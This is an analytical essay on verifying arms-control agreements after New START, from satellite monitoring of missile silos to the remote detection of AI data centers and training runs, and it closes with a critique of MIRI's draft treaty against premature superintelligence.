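Much of New START's verification had stopped before the treaty ended. Inspections had already stopped when Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. Russia also stopped supplying data, notifications and telemetry, and the United States responded by withholding its own. Both countries said they were keeping to the numerical limits.

In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe those limits for one more year. President Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally answered. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump wrote that he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding. Putin's spokesman confirmed the discussions,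 but American officials did not.

Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported in August that no dialogue was under way and that Moscow saw no point in further proposals.

On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps toward limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the statement also set no timetable and that Putin said it would not force countries to comply.

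None of this replaced Article X. Lavrov's statement concerned the central numerical limits, and Putin's offer did not include verification, so American acceptance alone would not have renewed the ban on interfering with satellites. The two countries may be keeping the treaty's limits without the clause that protected the means of checking them.

One older non-interference clause is probably still in force. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, includes the 1972 language. Krepon called the treaty "long-forgotten" and pointed out that it renews every five years unless one side gives notice at least six months before a term ends. It took effect in December 1990, so if neither government has given notice, the current term runs to December 2030.

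That clause protects only the means used to check the limit on tests. It might still cover a good deal, because a satellite that photographs a Russian test site also photographs silos. But the argument is much weaker for a satellite that isn't used to monitor tests. Krepon did not suggest that the treaty limits concealment, and Russia could put roofs over all its missile bases without violating the treaty.

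### Satellites instead of inspectors

Three months before New START ended, the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, published a plan by Morić and Korda for a successor without inspectors. They judge that Russia will not let inspectors back in soon, so they propose that both countries keep New START's limits, resume exchanging data and notifications, and renew the promise of non-interference. They would also add "cooperative technical means", agreed steps by which each side helps the other's satellites. The INF roof-opening would be a good example.

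Counting fixed launchers is the easy part of verification. A Minuteman silo is about 80 feet deep and 25 feet across, so digging one removes about 40,000 cubic feet of earth. In 2021, private analysts using commercial satellite images found hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months. Factories for mobile launchers, submarines and bombers are few and well known.

The host would open a silo's door on request during a set period to show whether there is a missile inside. The satellite pictures have to be very sharp. Commercial satellites have a resolution of about 30 centimeters, and Morić and Korda print an image at that resolution of a submarine with open hatches in which they cannot tell missile canisters from protective water seals. The best American government satellites have a resolution of 10 centimeters or better, which became public when Trump posted a secret photograph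 of an Iranian launch site in 2019. Morić and Korda think that resolution would probably be enough in good weather.

A country might also load an empty silo between satellite passes. Loading a large Russian SS-18 takes about twelve hours, so the observer needs pictures more than once every twelve hours. Cranes and transport vehicles show up at a much coarser resolution of 2.5 to 4.5 meters. The observer can use radar satellites to look for them at night and through cloud.

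Bombers and mobile launchers would carry large painted codes that a satellite can read. For warheads, the hosts would uncover a chosen missile's front section and leave the reentry vehicles in the open while a satellite passed. Satellite images can't show whether an object is a nuclear warhead or a decoy, but counting every object as a warhead gives an upper limit, and a host that mounted decoys would only use up its own allowance.

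The alternative for warheads is a counting rule, which assigns a fixed number to each type of missile. This needs no display, but the number is hard to choose. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, all 400 deployed American ICBMs carry one warhead, and about half could carry three. A rule of one per missile would be correct today, but it would still give 400 if the United States loaded the other warheads and had about 800. A rule of three for the missiles that can carry three would include those extra warheads, but it would overcount today's force by about 400.

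#### How well it would work

The best evidence for the plan comes from New START's last years. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia's suspension, the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. It reached this judgment without inspectors or cooperation from Moscow. But it also thought that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it by a small number. The Federation of American Scientists cites the assessment as proof of how capable national technical means can be, though the United States still could not tell whether Russia had broken the warhead limit.

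The American analysts probably also benefited from what inspectors had learned in earlier years, but that knowledge goes out of date as Russia builds new missiles. Morić and Korda accept that their system would at first be less likely to detect violations than one with inspectors, and expect it to improve as observers learn each base's routine. That expectation is reasonable for launchers, but observers cannot tell how many warheads are inside a closed silo, even after watching it for years.

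The host would also control many of the proposed aids. Morić and Korda suggest radar reflectors in empty silos and bright paint on missile shrouds, and they acknowledge that a cheater could use inflatable decoys or covers. Such aids help an honest government show that it is complying, but they do less to expose a dishonest one, which can install a reflector wherever it likes. Morić and Korda answer that faking hundreds of displays over many years, at times the other side chooses, would be expensive and risky. As with the nets of the 1970s, this is a good reason to think large-scale cheating is unlikely, but it does little to rule out a few extra warheads.

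Morić and Korda also claim that their measures would not require changes to the operational practices of nuclear forces. That is hard to believe, because a crew would have to open a silo and uncover a missile's warheads for a satellite, which it would not otherwise do, and other countries' satellites could be watching too. Russia's refusal to admit inspectors doesn't show that it would accept this instead. The INF treaty is only a modest precedent, since the Soviets agreed to open roofs over whole missiles, for three years, under a treaty that also let them inspect American bases.

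The report makes SALT II look like a better precedent than it was. It says both countries refrained from concealment that would impede verification, but the United States accused the Soviets of such concealment for encrypting telemetry. It also wrongly says that SALT I and II provided for short-notice inspections. This error weakens the report's own case, because the two agreements relied more completely on satellites than it recognizes.

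An informal arrangement, which Morić and Korda suggest as one option, would be quicker to conclude, but non-interference would remain only a political promise. Their plan also relies heavily on commercial satellites, partly so that a government could publish evidence of a violation without revealing what its secret satellites can see. That would remove one of the main difficulties of the 1970s. But the 1972 wording may not protect commercial satellites, so a new clause would have to mention them.

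The plan is weakest on tactical nuclear weapons, which now concern the United States most. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, called Russia's lead in these weapons an "intolerable disadvantage", and the United States wants any new treaty to cover them. Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 of them and says it keeps them in central storage. Morić and Korda propose watching the roads outside the bunkers with radar satellites that can detect small changes in the ground between two passes. Compacted sand or metal chains across the road would make a truck's tracks easier to see. This might reveal that something heavy had left a bunker, but not what it was or how many weapons remained inside. Morić and Korda would therefore begin with a few inspections of sites declared to hold no nuclear weapons.

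## What can be seen of AI development from outside a country

Satellites can photograph the bunkers where Russia stores tactical nuclear weapons, but not the weapons inside. Similarly, they can easily photograph an AI data center's buildings, cooling machinery and power lines, but they cannot observe the calculations its chips perform.

An agreement on AI might limit training or serving. Training creates a model by passing enormous amounts of data through many chips and adjusting the model after every batch. Serving, also called inference, runs the finished model for its users. Several proposals would limit the amount of calculation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). To check such a limit, a foreign government would have to locate the chips, estimate their number and find out what they had been calculating. Remote sensors are fairly good at locating large groups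 of chips and give a rough idea of their number, but they reveal almost nothing about the calculations.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of methods a government could use without the other side's consent: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers. It calls them all national technical means, although only remote sensing clearly fits the 1972 meaning of the phrase. It suggests that commitments like those in START could protect remote sensing from interference. Such commitments would do little for a government that relies on customs data or whistleblowers.

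### Buildings, cooling and heat

From above, the main hall of a data center looks much like a warehouse, with a large footprint and a flat, often pale roof, but the equipment around it is distinctive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers from public sources, looks for a combination of three features, described in its *Methodology*. The first is cooling equipment, which usually extends outside the building as rows of boxes with fans on top because AI chips produce so much heat. The second is a line of diesel generators beside the hall for emergency power. The third is a substation that connects the site to the grid. In the United States, the substation is usually an open gray slab covered with electrical equipment, while in China it is often inside a building with cables coming out.

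Satellites are most useful while a data center is under construction. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2, with ten-meter pixels, are enough to show when crews clear the land and put on the roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit takes images with pixels of about 30 centimeters. Before the roof goes on, a good image of the foundations may show where the rows of computers will stand, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

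Images can also help check an owner's claims. On 21 April 2025, the company Khazna announced that it had completed the "steel structures" of its new data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the metal framework was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase, but the case shows how a government could check a treaty declaration about a site under construction.

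Heat can show whether a finished site is running. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and coolers run constantly. Thermal cameras in space have long been too coarse to show much detail, but HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists expects this to be sharp enough to show useful signs of activity, but leaves testing this to future research.

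These methods work better for confirming a suspected site than for finding an unknown one. Epoch AI usually starts with a public lead, such as a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. For example, a newspaper report of Amazon data centers in Mississippi led its researchers to search images of Madison County, where they found a large area of cleared land and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

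### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment, since the coolers have to remove the heat that the computers produce. Its researchers used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how capacity depends on the type of unit, the number and width of its fans, and its floor area. They then calculate:

computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

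total site power = computing power × site overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The site overhead adds the electricity for cooling and everything else. It is normally 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and used the model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

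Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its figures for computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The researchers tuned the model on some of the same data they used to test it, so the error may be larger at unfamiliar sites. They also have to identify the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. For xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the cooling estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300.

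Estimating computing capacity from power adds more uncertainty, because two buildings with the same coolers can differ severalfold in capacity if one holds newer chips. If nobody has disclosed the chip type, Epoch AI infers it from the owner's recent purchases and assumes that chips begin operating about three months after their sale. It reports computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

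On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because the world total is itself estimated from chip sales. Most of the listed sites are in the United States. Coverage elsewhere is growing, and in November Epoch AI published a report on Huawei's Horinger data center in China. But outside researchers have much less evidence in countries that publish few permits. Epoch AI also warns that it misses many sites below 100 megawatts, and that standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside.

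The 46 percent figure probably understates what a major government could do. Epoch AI chooses which sites to research and buys its pictures commercially. An intelligence agency can photograph a whole country repeatedly with sharper cameras. But the agency would have to search for sites whose owners never announced them, so Epoch AI's results in the United States are a poor guide to how well the agency would do.

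### Power, purchases and messages

Substations and power plants are a second way to estimate a site's size. In July 2024 the Memphis utility published a satellite image marking a planned 150-megawatt substation for Colossus. Later images showed another substation of about the same size, which suggested a further 150 megawatts. The utility had said in May 2025 that xAI had asked for another 150 megawatts.

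Photographs also settled a dispute about the site's gas turbines. The permits available to xAI covered 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from a chartered aircraft showed 35 by April 2025. The company removed the extra ones after public complaints, and a satellite image in October showed 12. Turbines stand outdoors and, like missile silos, are easy to count. A foreign government would have needed permission to send the aircraft, but it could have counted the turbines with a good satellite.

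A photograph shows how much electricity a site can take, but measuring how much it uses requires meters, which can detect quite small loads. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100 chips and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 average American homes. Utilities already find loads of this size. In British Columbia, the power company compared readings along its lines with customers' meters and cut electricity theft, much of it by cannabis growers, by more than 80 percent.

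Parshall's method depends on trustworthy data from the local grid, and inspectors would still have to visit some places. It therefore suits a government policing its own territory. A foreign government would need the host country to hand over the readings, and the host would control the meters even if it were breaking an agreement.

Chip sales are easier to follow from abroad because so few companies make advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all of the most advanced ones, and three firms supply their high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough ceiling on the size of a hidden cluster, not evidence that one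 exists. Sales records show who bought a chip but not where it is now, and they would presumably be less complete for chips that a country makes and uses at home.

Intercepted communications are the least predictable source. A training run has no equivalent of the telemetry from a missile test. Because the chips exchange results constantly, developers normally put them in one building and connect them by cable, so a distant listening post can pick up little. Spies and hackers might learn much more. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, considers such operations very capable of revealing important information, but unlikely to give reliable, continuing access to all the computations in a rival's data centers. A government that hacked a data center would also struggle to claim the protection that the 1972 clauses gave to means used in accordance with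 international law.

### Undeclared sites

According to the verification studies of 2025 and 2026, satellites can find very large data centers but quickly become less useful as the sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten put the threshold at around 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts. A site that powerful normally needs big cooling towers or chiller plants, although its computers fit into about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a small building with that much cooling stands out. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a hotel, and at 100 kilowatts nothing on the outside is distinctive.

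The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes mainly from an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Parshall also writes that sites above about 10 megawatts are easy to detect, but cites Koopmanschap and Barten for it, so the second paper adds no independent evidence.

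Searching a country is also harder than classifying a picture. The United States has 5.9 million commercial buildings. If a classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a national search would produce about 5,900 false alarms, and analysts would have to check each against other evidence.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is hiding sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undeclared ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. They admit that researchers have hardly studied deliberate concealment, so this range is based on judgment.

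Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could train a leading model on the seabed. They found it unlikely, mainly because large clusters need constant hands-on repair. Meta's training of one Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. They also concluded that satellites would be most likely to detect such a site during construction or repair, and that other sensors would be much less dependable once it was running. Soviet missile submarines were similarly easiest to count as they left the shipyard.

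Training might also become less concentrated. Developers can divide a run among several sites that exchange results less often, though this makes training somewhat less efficient. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that this will work well, so that their proposals would still hold if it does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if the method keeps improving, outsiders could within a decade lose the ability to detect the largest runs by physical means.

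The studies therefore give satellites a supporting role. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared computing from making sure there is no undeclared computing. It lists satellite images among "less robust" supplements to its main methods. It counts national intelligence work as a main method, since a government may be able to do it alone, but calls its effectiveness unclear. Harack and colleagues are more positive about undeclared sites, because a government that leaves a site out of its declaration has to worry that a rival will find it anyway. Both views are reasonable. A moderate chance of discovery may deter a government with a lot to lose, but it does not let the other side state confidently that no hidden site exists, as American analysts did about new missile complexes in 1968.

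### How large a training run has to be

Whether this level of detection is enough depends on how much training an agreement allows. Suppose a developer has 90 days to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP on H100 chips. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues estimated that the largest runs used about 10^25 FLOP, a hundredth of that.

1. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the chips together must perform 1.29 × 10^20 operations a second.
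2. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 percent of peak speed, each one delivers about 396 trillion.
3. Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 325,000 chips.
4. If the whole site draws 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, it needs about 455 megawatts.

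The number of chips and the power are both proportional to the size of the run, so a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 325 chips and less than half a megawatt, roughly the average electricity consumption of 380 American homes.

Recent sources support the power assumption. Parshall's figures come to about 1.6 kilowatts per chip with cooling, and Teague and colleagues allow 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, or 1.5 kilowatts each. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a real site with 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for computing, which is 1.4 kilowatts each after adding 20 percent for the rest of the site. Parshall also assumes that chips run at 40 percent of peak speed.

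As far as Epoch AI knows, most leading training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. If the chips still reach 40 percent of their peak speed, the large run needs only about 162,000 of them and 230 megawatts of power.

Newer chips reduce the power needed still further. Parshall estimates that a recent Nvidia server uses about 0.66 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling, roughly half as much as an H100 server. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts in 2028, or about 0.52 kilowatts each for the whole site. Its computing capacity would grow four and a half times while its power grew by two-thirds. At that efficiency and with 8-bit numbers, the run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 85 megawatts, less than a fifth of the first estimate.

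| Training run in 90 days | H100 chips, 16-bit numbers | Site power, H100 chips and 16-bit numbers | Site power, expected 2028 chips and 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 325,000 | 455 MW | 85 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 46 MW | 8.5 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 4.6 MW | 0.9 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP | 325 | 0.5 MW | 0.1 MW |

The 90 days are also an assumption, and a slower run needs fewer chips. Parshall calculates that a run of 10^27 FLOP spread over two years would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts. At the current pace of progress, few developers would want to wait that long, because a run that started later with better chips and methods would overtake theirs after about four and a half months. But an agreement that slowed progress would make long runs more attractive.

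The lower the permitted limit, the harder it is to check by satellite. Exceeding a limit of 10^27 FLOP would take a site well above 10 megawatts on any of these assumptions. A limit of 10^26 looks checkable if the site uses H100s, but with the chips expected in 2028 the site would be just below the size that Clymer's classifier reliably recognized. At 10^24, a site is indistinguishable from an ordinary business. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals with strict limits on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so the choice among them largely determines whether satellites could be the main means of verification.

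Limits on large sites also weaken as chips improve. An agreement could set a ceiling in megawatts, which satellites measure fairly well, but better chips would allow more training under it every year. A ceiling in FLOP would stay fixed, but smaller and smaller sites would be able to break it.

### What a perfect image cannot show

Suppose a satellite photographs a site perfectly and analysts establish that it draws 100 megawatts. With H100s and 16-bit numbers, the site could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. With the chips expected in 2028 and 8-bit numbers, it could complete one of about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in the same time. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, analysts could not tell from the photograph whether the site could break it in 90 days, or whether its chips had done any training at all.

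Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. Even if analysts know from other evidence that a site holds AI chips, they still have to find out whether it trains models or deploys them. Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one that may be used to experiment on, train and deploy models, because the same chips can do all three. The owner can switch between these uses without changing anything outside the building.

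Power use differs between training a model and serving users, but only on a timescale of seconds. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then slow down together to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Users' requests arrive at random and don't produce this rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting the rhythm even as its speed drifts. In simulations where the operator did not try to disguise training, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Against the most effective disguise tested, it detected 87 percent over a full day.

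These are good results, but the power readings came from a computer model, not a working data center, and other machinery with a similar cycle can also set off the detector. The bigger problem for a distant monitor is that the method needs a meter at the site that takes at least two readings a second and that the operator cannot tamper with. The host country has to cooperate in installing and protecting this meter, much as the Soviet Union had to open its garage roofs under the INF Treaty.

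Even a meter at a data center would not identify the AI model in use there. AI companies rent much of their computing capacity from cloud companies, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangements for a particular site are often secret. Epoch AI has estimated the chips at the Omaha site, but its entry marks the user as "speculative". A foreign government could know a site's location, size and owner and still not know whether the site was being used to train a new model, improve an old one or answer customers' questions. Daley adds that one cluster may be used for permitted research, commercial work, intelligence analysis and military work.

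A model's capability is even harder to infer from satellite images. The amount of training is only a rough guide to it, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Parshall uses a current rate of improvement of about threefold a year. If that rate continued, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take about 10^26 in two years. A site of about 10 megawatts could supply that in 90 days with the chips expected in 2028. Daley also points out that a finished model can gain new abilities without a new training run by using more computation on each answer. A limit on training does not cover this extra computation, because it happens while the model is serving users.

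Missile silos were easier to monitor because a silo has essentially one use, so a government could learn most of what the Interim Agreement required it to know by counting them. Harack and colleagues cite the naval agreements of the 1920s as an earlier example. Those agreements needed no inspectors because governments thought nobody could build warships in secret. A ceiling on the number or size of very large data centers might work in a similar way. For rules about what data centers compute, Harack and colleagues conclude that unilateral monitoring is "of limited use" and that governments could not verify such rules today. They think this could change within about five years of serious work, using security features in the chips or monitoring devices in the data centers. The owner would have to let foreign experts examine either one.

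## A draft AI agreement that borrows the 1972 wording

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft of rules about what data centers compute. It repeats the promises that protected satellites in 1972, although satellites cannot check most such rules. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, published the draft in November 2025. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent the creation of superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist yet.

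The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Parties would have to keep every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, in a declared and monitored facility. They would also restrict research that makes training much more efficient. The draft combines the 1972 wording with a limit that satellites are particularly bad at checking, because a site that can exceed 10^24 FLOP in 90 days looks like an ordinary business from above.

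### The borrowed clauses

Article X of the draft takes its monitoring clauses almost word for word from the ABM Treaty. Each party agrees to use its national technical means in accordance with international law, not to interfere with those of other parties, and not to use deliberate concealment measures that impede verification.

The draft departs from the 1972 text in a few places. It defines national technical means and includes "cyber" capabilities among them. It protects the means of many parties instead of one. It also leaves out the current-practices exemption, and the commentary on Article X does not explain why.

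MIRI's draft keeps the word "deliberate" and has no exemption, whereas the INF Treaty's negotiators dropped the word and kept a narrower exemption. If a government covered something and said the cover was there to keep out the rain, the parties would repeat the dispute over the Minuteman shelters.

Suppose a Chinese company puts a data center's substation inside a building, as Chinese companies often do. The building makes it harder to estimate the site's power from a satellite photograph. Under an exemption like the one from 1972, China could answer that this is how it normally builds. Under the draft, it would have to argue that the company had another purpose, such as keeping out dust or noise. The United States could object even to substations that were indoors before the agreement, because the ban covers the use of concealment as well as new construction.

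Dropping the exemption does have an advantage, because AI companies change their buildings and methods every few years, and a rule that protected one year's practices would soon cause arguments about what they had been. A short list of permitted covers would also have avoided this problem, without making every case depend on motive.

### Hacking as a protected means

The draft's definition of national technical means covers "satellite, aerial, cyber, signals, imagery (including thermal), and other remote-sensing capabilities" that parties use for verification. Because Article X requires parties to respect international law, "aerial" presumably covers only aircraft that stay outside the other country's airspace.

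The same condition's effect on "cyber" is harder to determine. Governments disagree about whether entering another country's computers without permission violates its sovereignty. A government that thinks it does could argue that Article X protects only activities such as studying internet traffic that crosses the observer's own territory. The observer could reply that "cyber" would then add very little to "signals". A similar argument supported the lawfulness of satellites in 1972, but it is weaker for hacking because the draft provides many other ways to check compliance.

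An American company might encrypt the traffic between its data centers to protect its model and customers' data from theft. The encryption could also prevent a Chinese agency from learning whether the sites were training a model together.

The first difficulty is that the ban on concealment may not cover private companies. In Article IV, each party promises not to exceed the training limits and not to let "any entity within its jurisdiction" exceed them. Article X says only that each party will not use concealment measures. This hardly mattered in 1972, when the two governments controlled the silos and the submarines, but private companies own most AI data centers. Read literally, Article X forbids the company's encryption only if the government is behind it. A government could then let its companies do the hiding, although a separate rule in Article V would still forbid it to conceal chips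 to keep them out of declared facilities.

If the ban does cover companies, the case depends on what "deliberate" means. If it only means "on purpose", most data centers could be in violation on the first day, since every company that encrypts its traffic does so on purpose. If it means "intended to defeat verification", the Chinese agency would have to prove a motive it cannot observe.

The SALT II compromise on encryption would be difficult to apply to AI. A missile designer could encrypt the guidance data and leave the fuel flow readable. Traffic between data centers may contain the intermediate results of a training run or a hospital's records, and a company cannot leave the training results unencrypted for a foreign agency without exposing them to everyone else.

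Suppose a foreign agency has been reading a site's power use through a flaw in the software that runs the cooling system. The company's engineers find and patch the flaw, and the agency can no longer get the readings. The promise of non-interference does not contain the word "deliberate", so a literal reading would make even this routine repair a violation.

Unlike the ABM Treaty, MIRI's draft has no special provision for unintended interference, but a party may raise an "ambiguous situation" under Article XI. The other party must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and clarify the situation within five days. To complain, however, the agency would have to reveal that it had been inside the system and roughly how, so it would probably keep quiet and look for another flaw.

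The engineers might also find the intruder. A satellite can photograph a country without any help, but a spying tool inside a computer keeps working only if the owner leaves it there. Criminals or another government may be able to get in the same way, and the owner cannot easily tell whether an intruder is measuring power use for a treaty or copying the company's best model. Scher and colleagues recommend better security for AI projects, to keep models away from terrorists and rogue states, but a company cannot follow that advice and also preserve a foreign agency's access.

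Negotiators could add an exemption for ordinary security work. That would protect the engineers, but it would leave little of the promise, because finding and removing intruders is ordinary security work. Taking "cyber" out of the definition would be simpler. Agencies would still hack each other's data centers, as they presumably do now, and companies would remain free to stop them. The draft would lose one possible benefit, since governments that had accepted hacking as verification might react more calmly when they discovered it.

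### Many parties

Promising many countries not to interfere with their satellites is little harder than promising one. If the promise also covers hacking, a country might have to tolerate tools from a dozen intelligence services in the same data center. Tools placed by countries outside the agreement would not be protected, so an owner who found one would need to know who had put it there before deciding whether to remove it.

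The benefits would also be uneven, because most countries have no reconnaissance satellites and the draft, unlike the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, does not mention "multinational" means. A new Coalition Technical Body would collect information from the parties and would have to pass all of it to the United States and China, but the draft does not guarantee other members the same access. Those members would promise not to interfere with the two countries' monitoring and would depend on them for much of the resulting information.

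### What the draft adds to remote monitoring

Scher and colleagues write that national technical means "would not be sufficient for detecting all dangerous violations". In an appendix, they rate how useful each method of international verification is for finding clusters of different sizes. Satellites and aircraft are rated very useful for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more and somewhat useful at 1,000, with no rating at 100. Supply-chain records and whistleblowers are rated very useful for clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents.

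The same appendix gives the time each cluster would need to reach 10^24 FLOP. At peak speed, 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days and 100 would take 117. At a more realistic 40 percent of peak, they would take about 29 and 292 days. A cluster that satellites would probably miss could therefore break the main limit within a year.

Article VII provides continuous on-site verification at declared sites. The methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network meters, and devices in the chips that could disable them remotely. Inspectors could also rerun a declared computation to check the operator's reported result. If the available methods cannot establish that the chips are doing permitted work, the owner must switch them off. This puts the burden of proof on the owner, as the Heritage Foundation had proposed for covers in 1978, but it is more practical here because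 inspectors are already on site.

The draft relies partly on people who know about undeclared sites to report them. It forbids retaliation against employees, contractors, suppliers and others who report violations, cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them, and offers them and their families asylum. This could work well, since a large secret project needs many workers and some may share the fear of superintelligence that led to the agreement. But it would help less in a country where people doubt they could leave safely, and a rival could not tell whether a lack of reports meant there were no violations.

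The last addition is the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. Inspectors could make up to 20 visits a year in each country. Remote monitoring has to narrow the list of suspected sites first, because at that rate inspectors would need 295 years to check the 5,900 false alarms that a satellite search of American commercial buildings could produce.

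The 20 visits are also not guaranteed, because each inspection needs a consensus of the Executive Council. The council initially consists of the United States and China, so each can veto an inspection on its own territory. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

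Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence. This version has almost the same monitoring clauses, but its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and approves inspections by majority vote. Majority voting would make it much easier to inspect a powerful country that had something to hide, but it would also make powerful countries less willing to join. That is probably why the other draft's two-member council gives each member a veto.

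### Monitoring that supplies targets

Article XII allows a party to take "Protective Actions" against any country, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that that country is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the rules. These actions include computer sabotage, the seizure of chips and military attacks on data centers. They should be a last resort, and except in emergencies, a party should try sanctions and other pressure first. The other parties agree not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

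Khrushchev argued that only a country planning to strike first would want to know where missile bases were. The draft makes that argument harder to dismiss because it requires countries to concentrate their chips at a limited number of declared sites, gives Washington and Beijing all the information the technical body collects about those sites, and specifies when a party may bomb the sites.

The problem is worse for hacking. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy Iranian uranium centrifuges, as a precedent for Article XII. A tool that can read a cooling system's settings can often change them too. Article X could require a country to leave such a tool in place, while Article XII could permit the tool's owner to wreck the chips with it. The tool would stop being a protected means of verification once its owner used it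 for sabotage, but the chips would already be damaged.

The voting rules add to the danger. China could veto an inspection of a suspected site in China but not an American attack on it, because a party can act without the Council's approval and the Council reviews the action afterward. If a finding against the attacker requires consensus, as most Council decisions do, the United States could block it. A country under suspicion would therefore have a strong reason to accept an inspection, which may be useful. But misreading a photograph could also have much worse consequences than in the 1970s, when the two sides argued about nets for years and neither attacked a shipyard.

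MIRI defends the article as realistic. Its *Summary* points out that states acted against security threats long before modern treaties, and presents the agreement as a way to give them alternatives to war. Scher and colleagues add that clear rules on force would strengthen deterrence and make abuse less likely, though they acknowledge that similar agreements often leave threats of force implicit.

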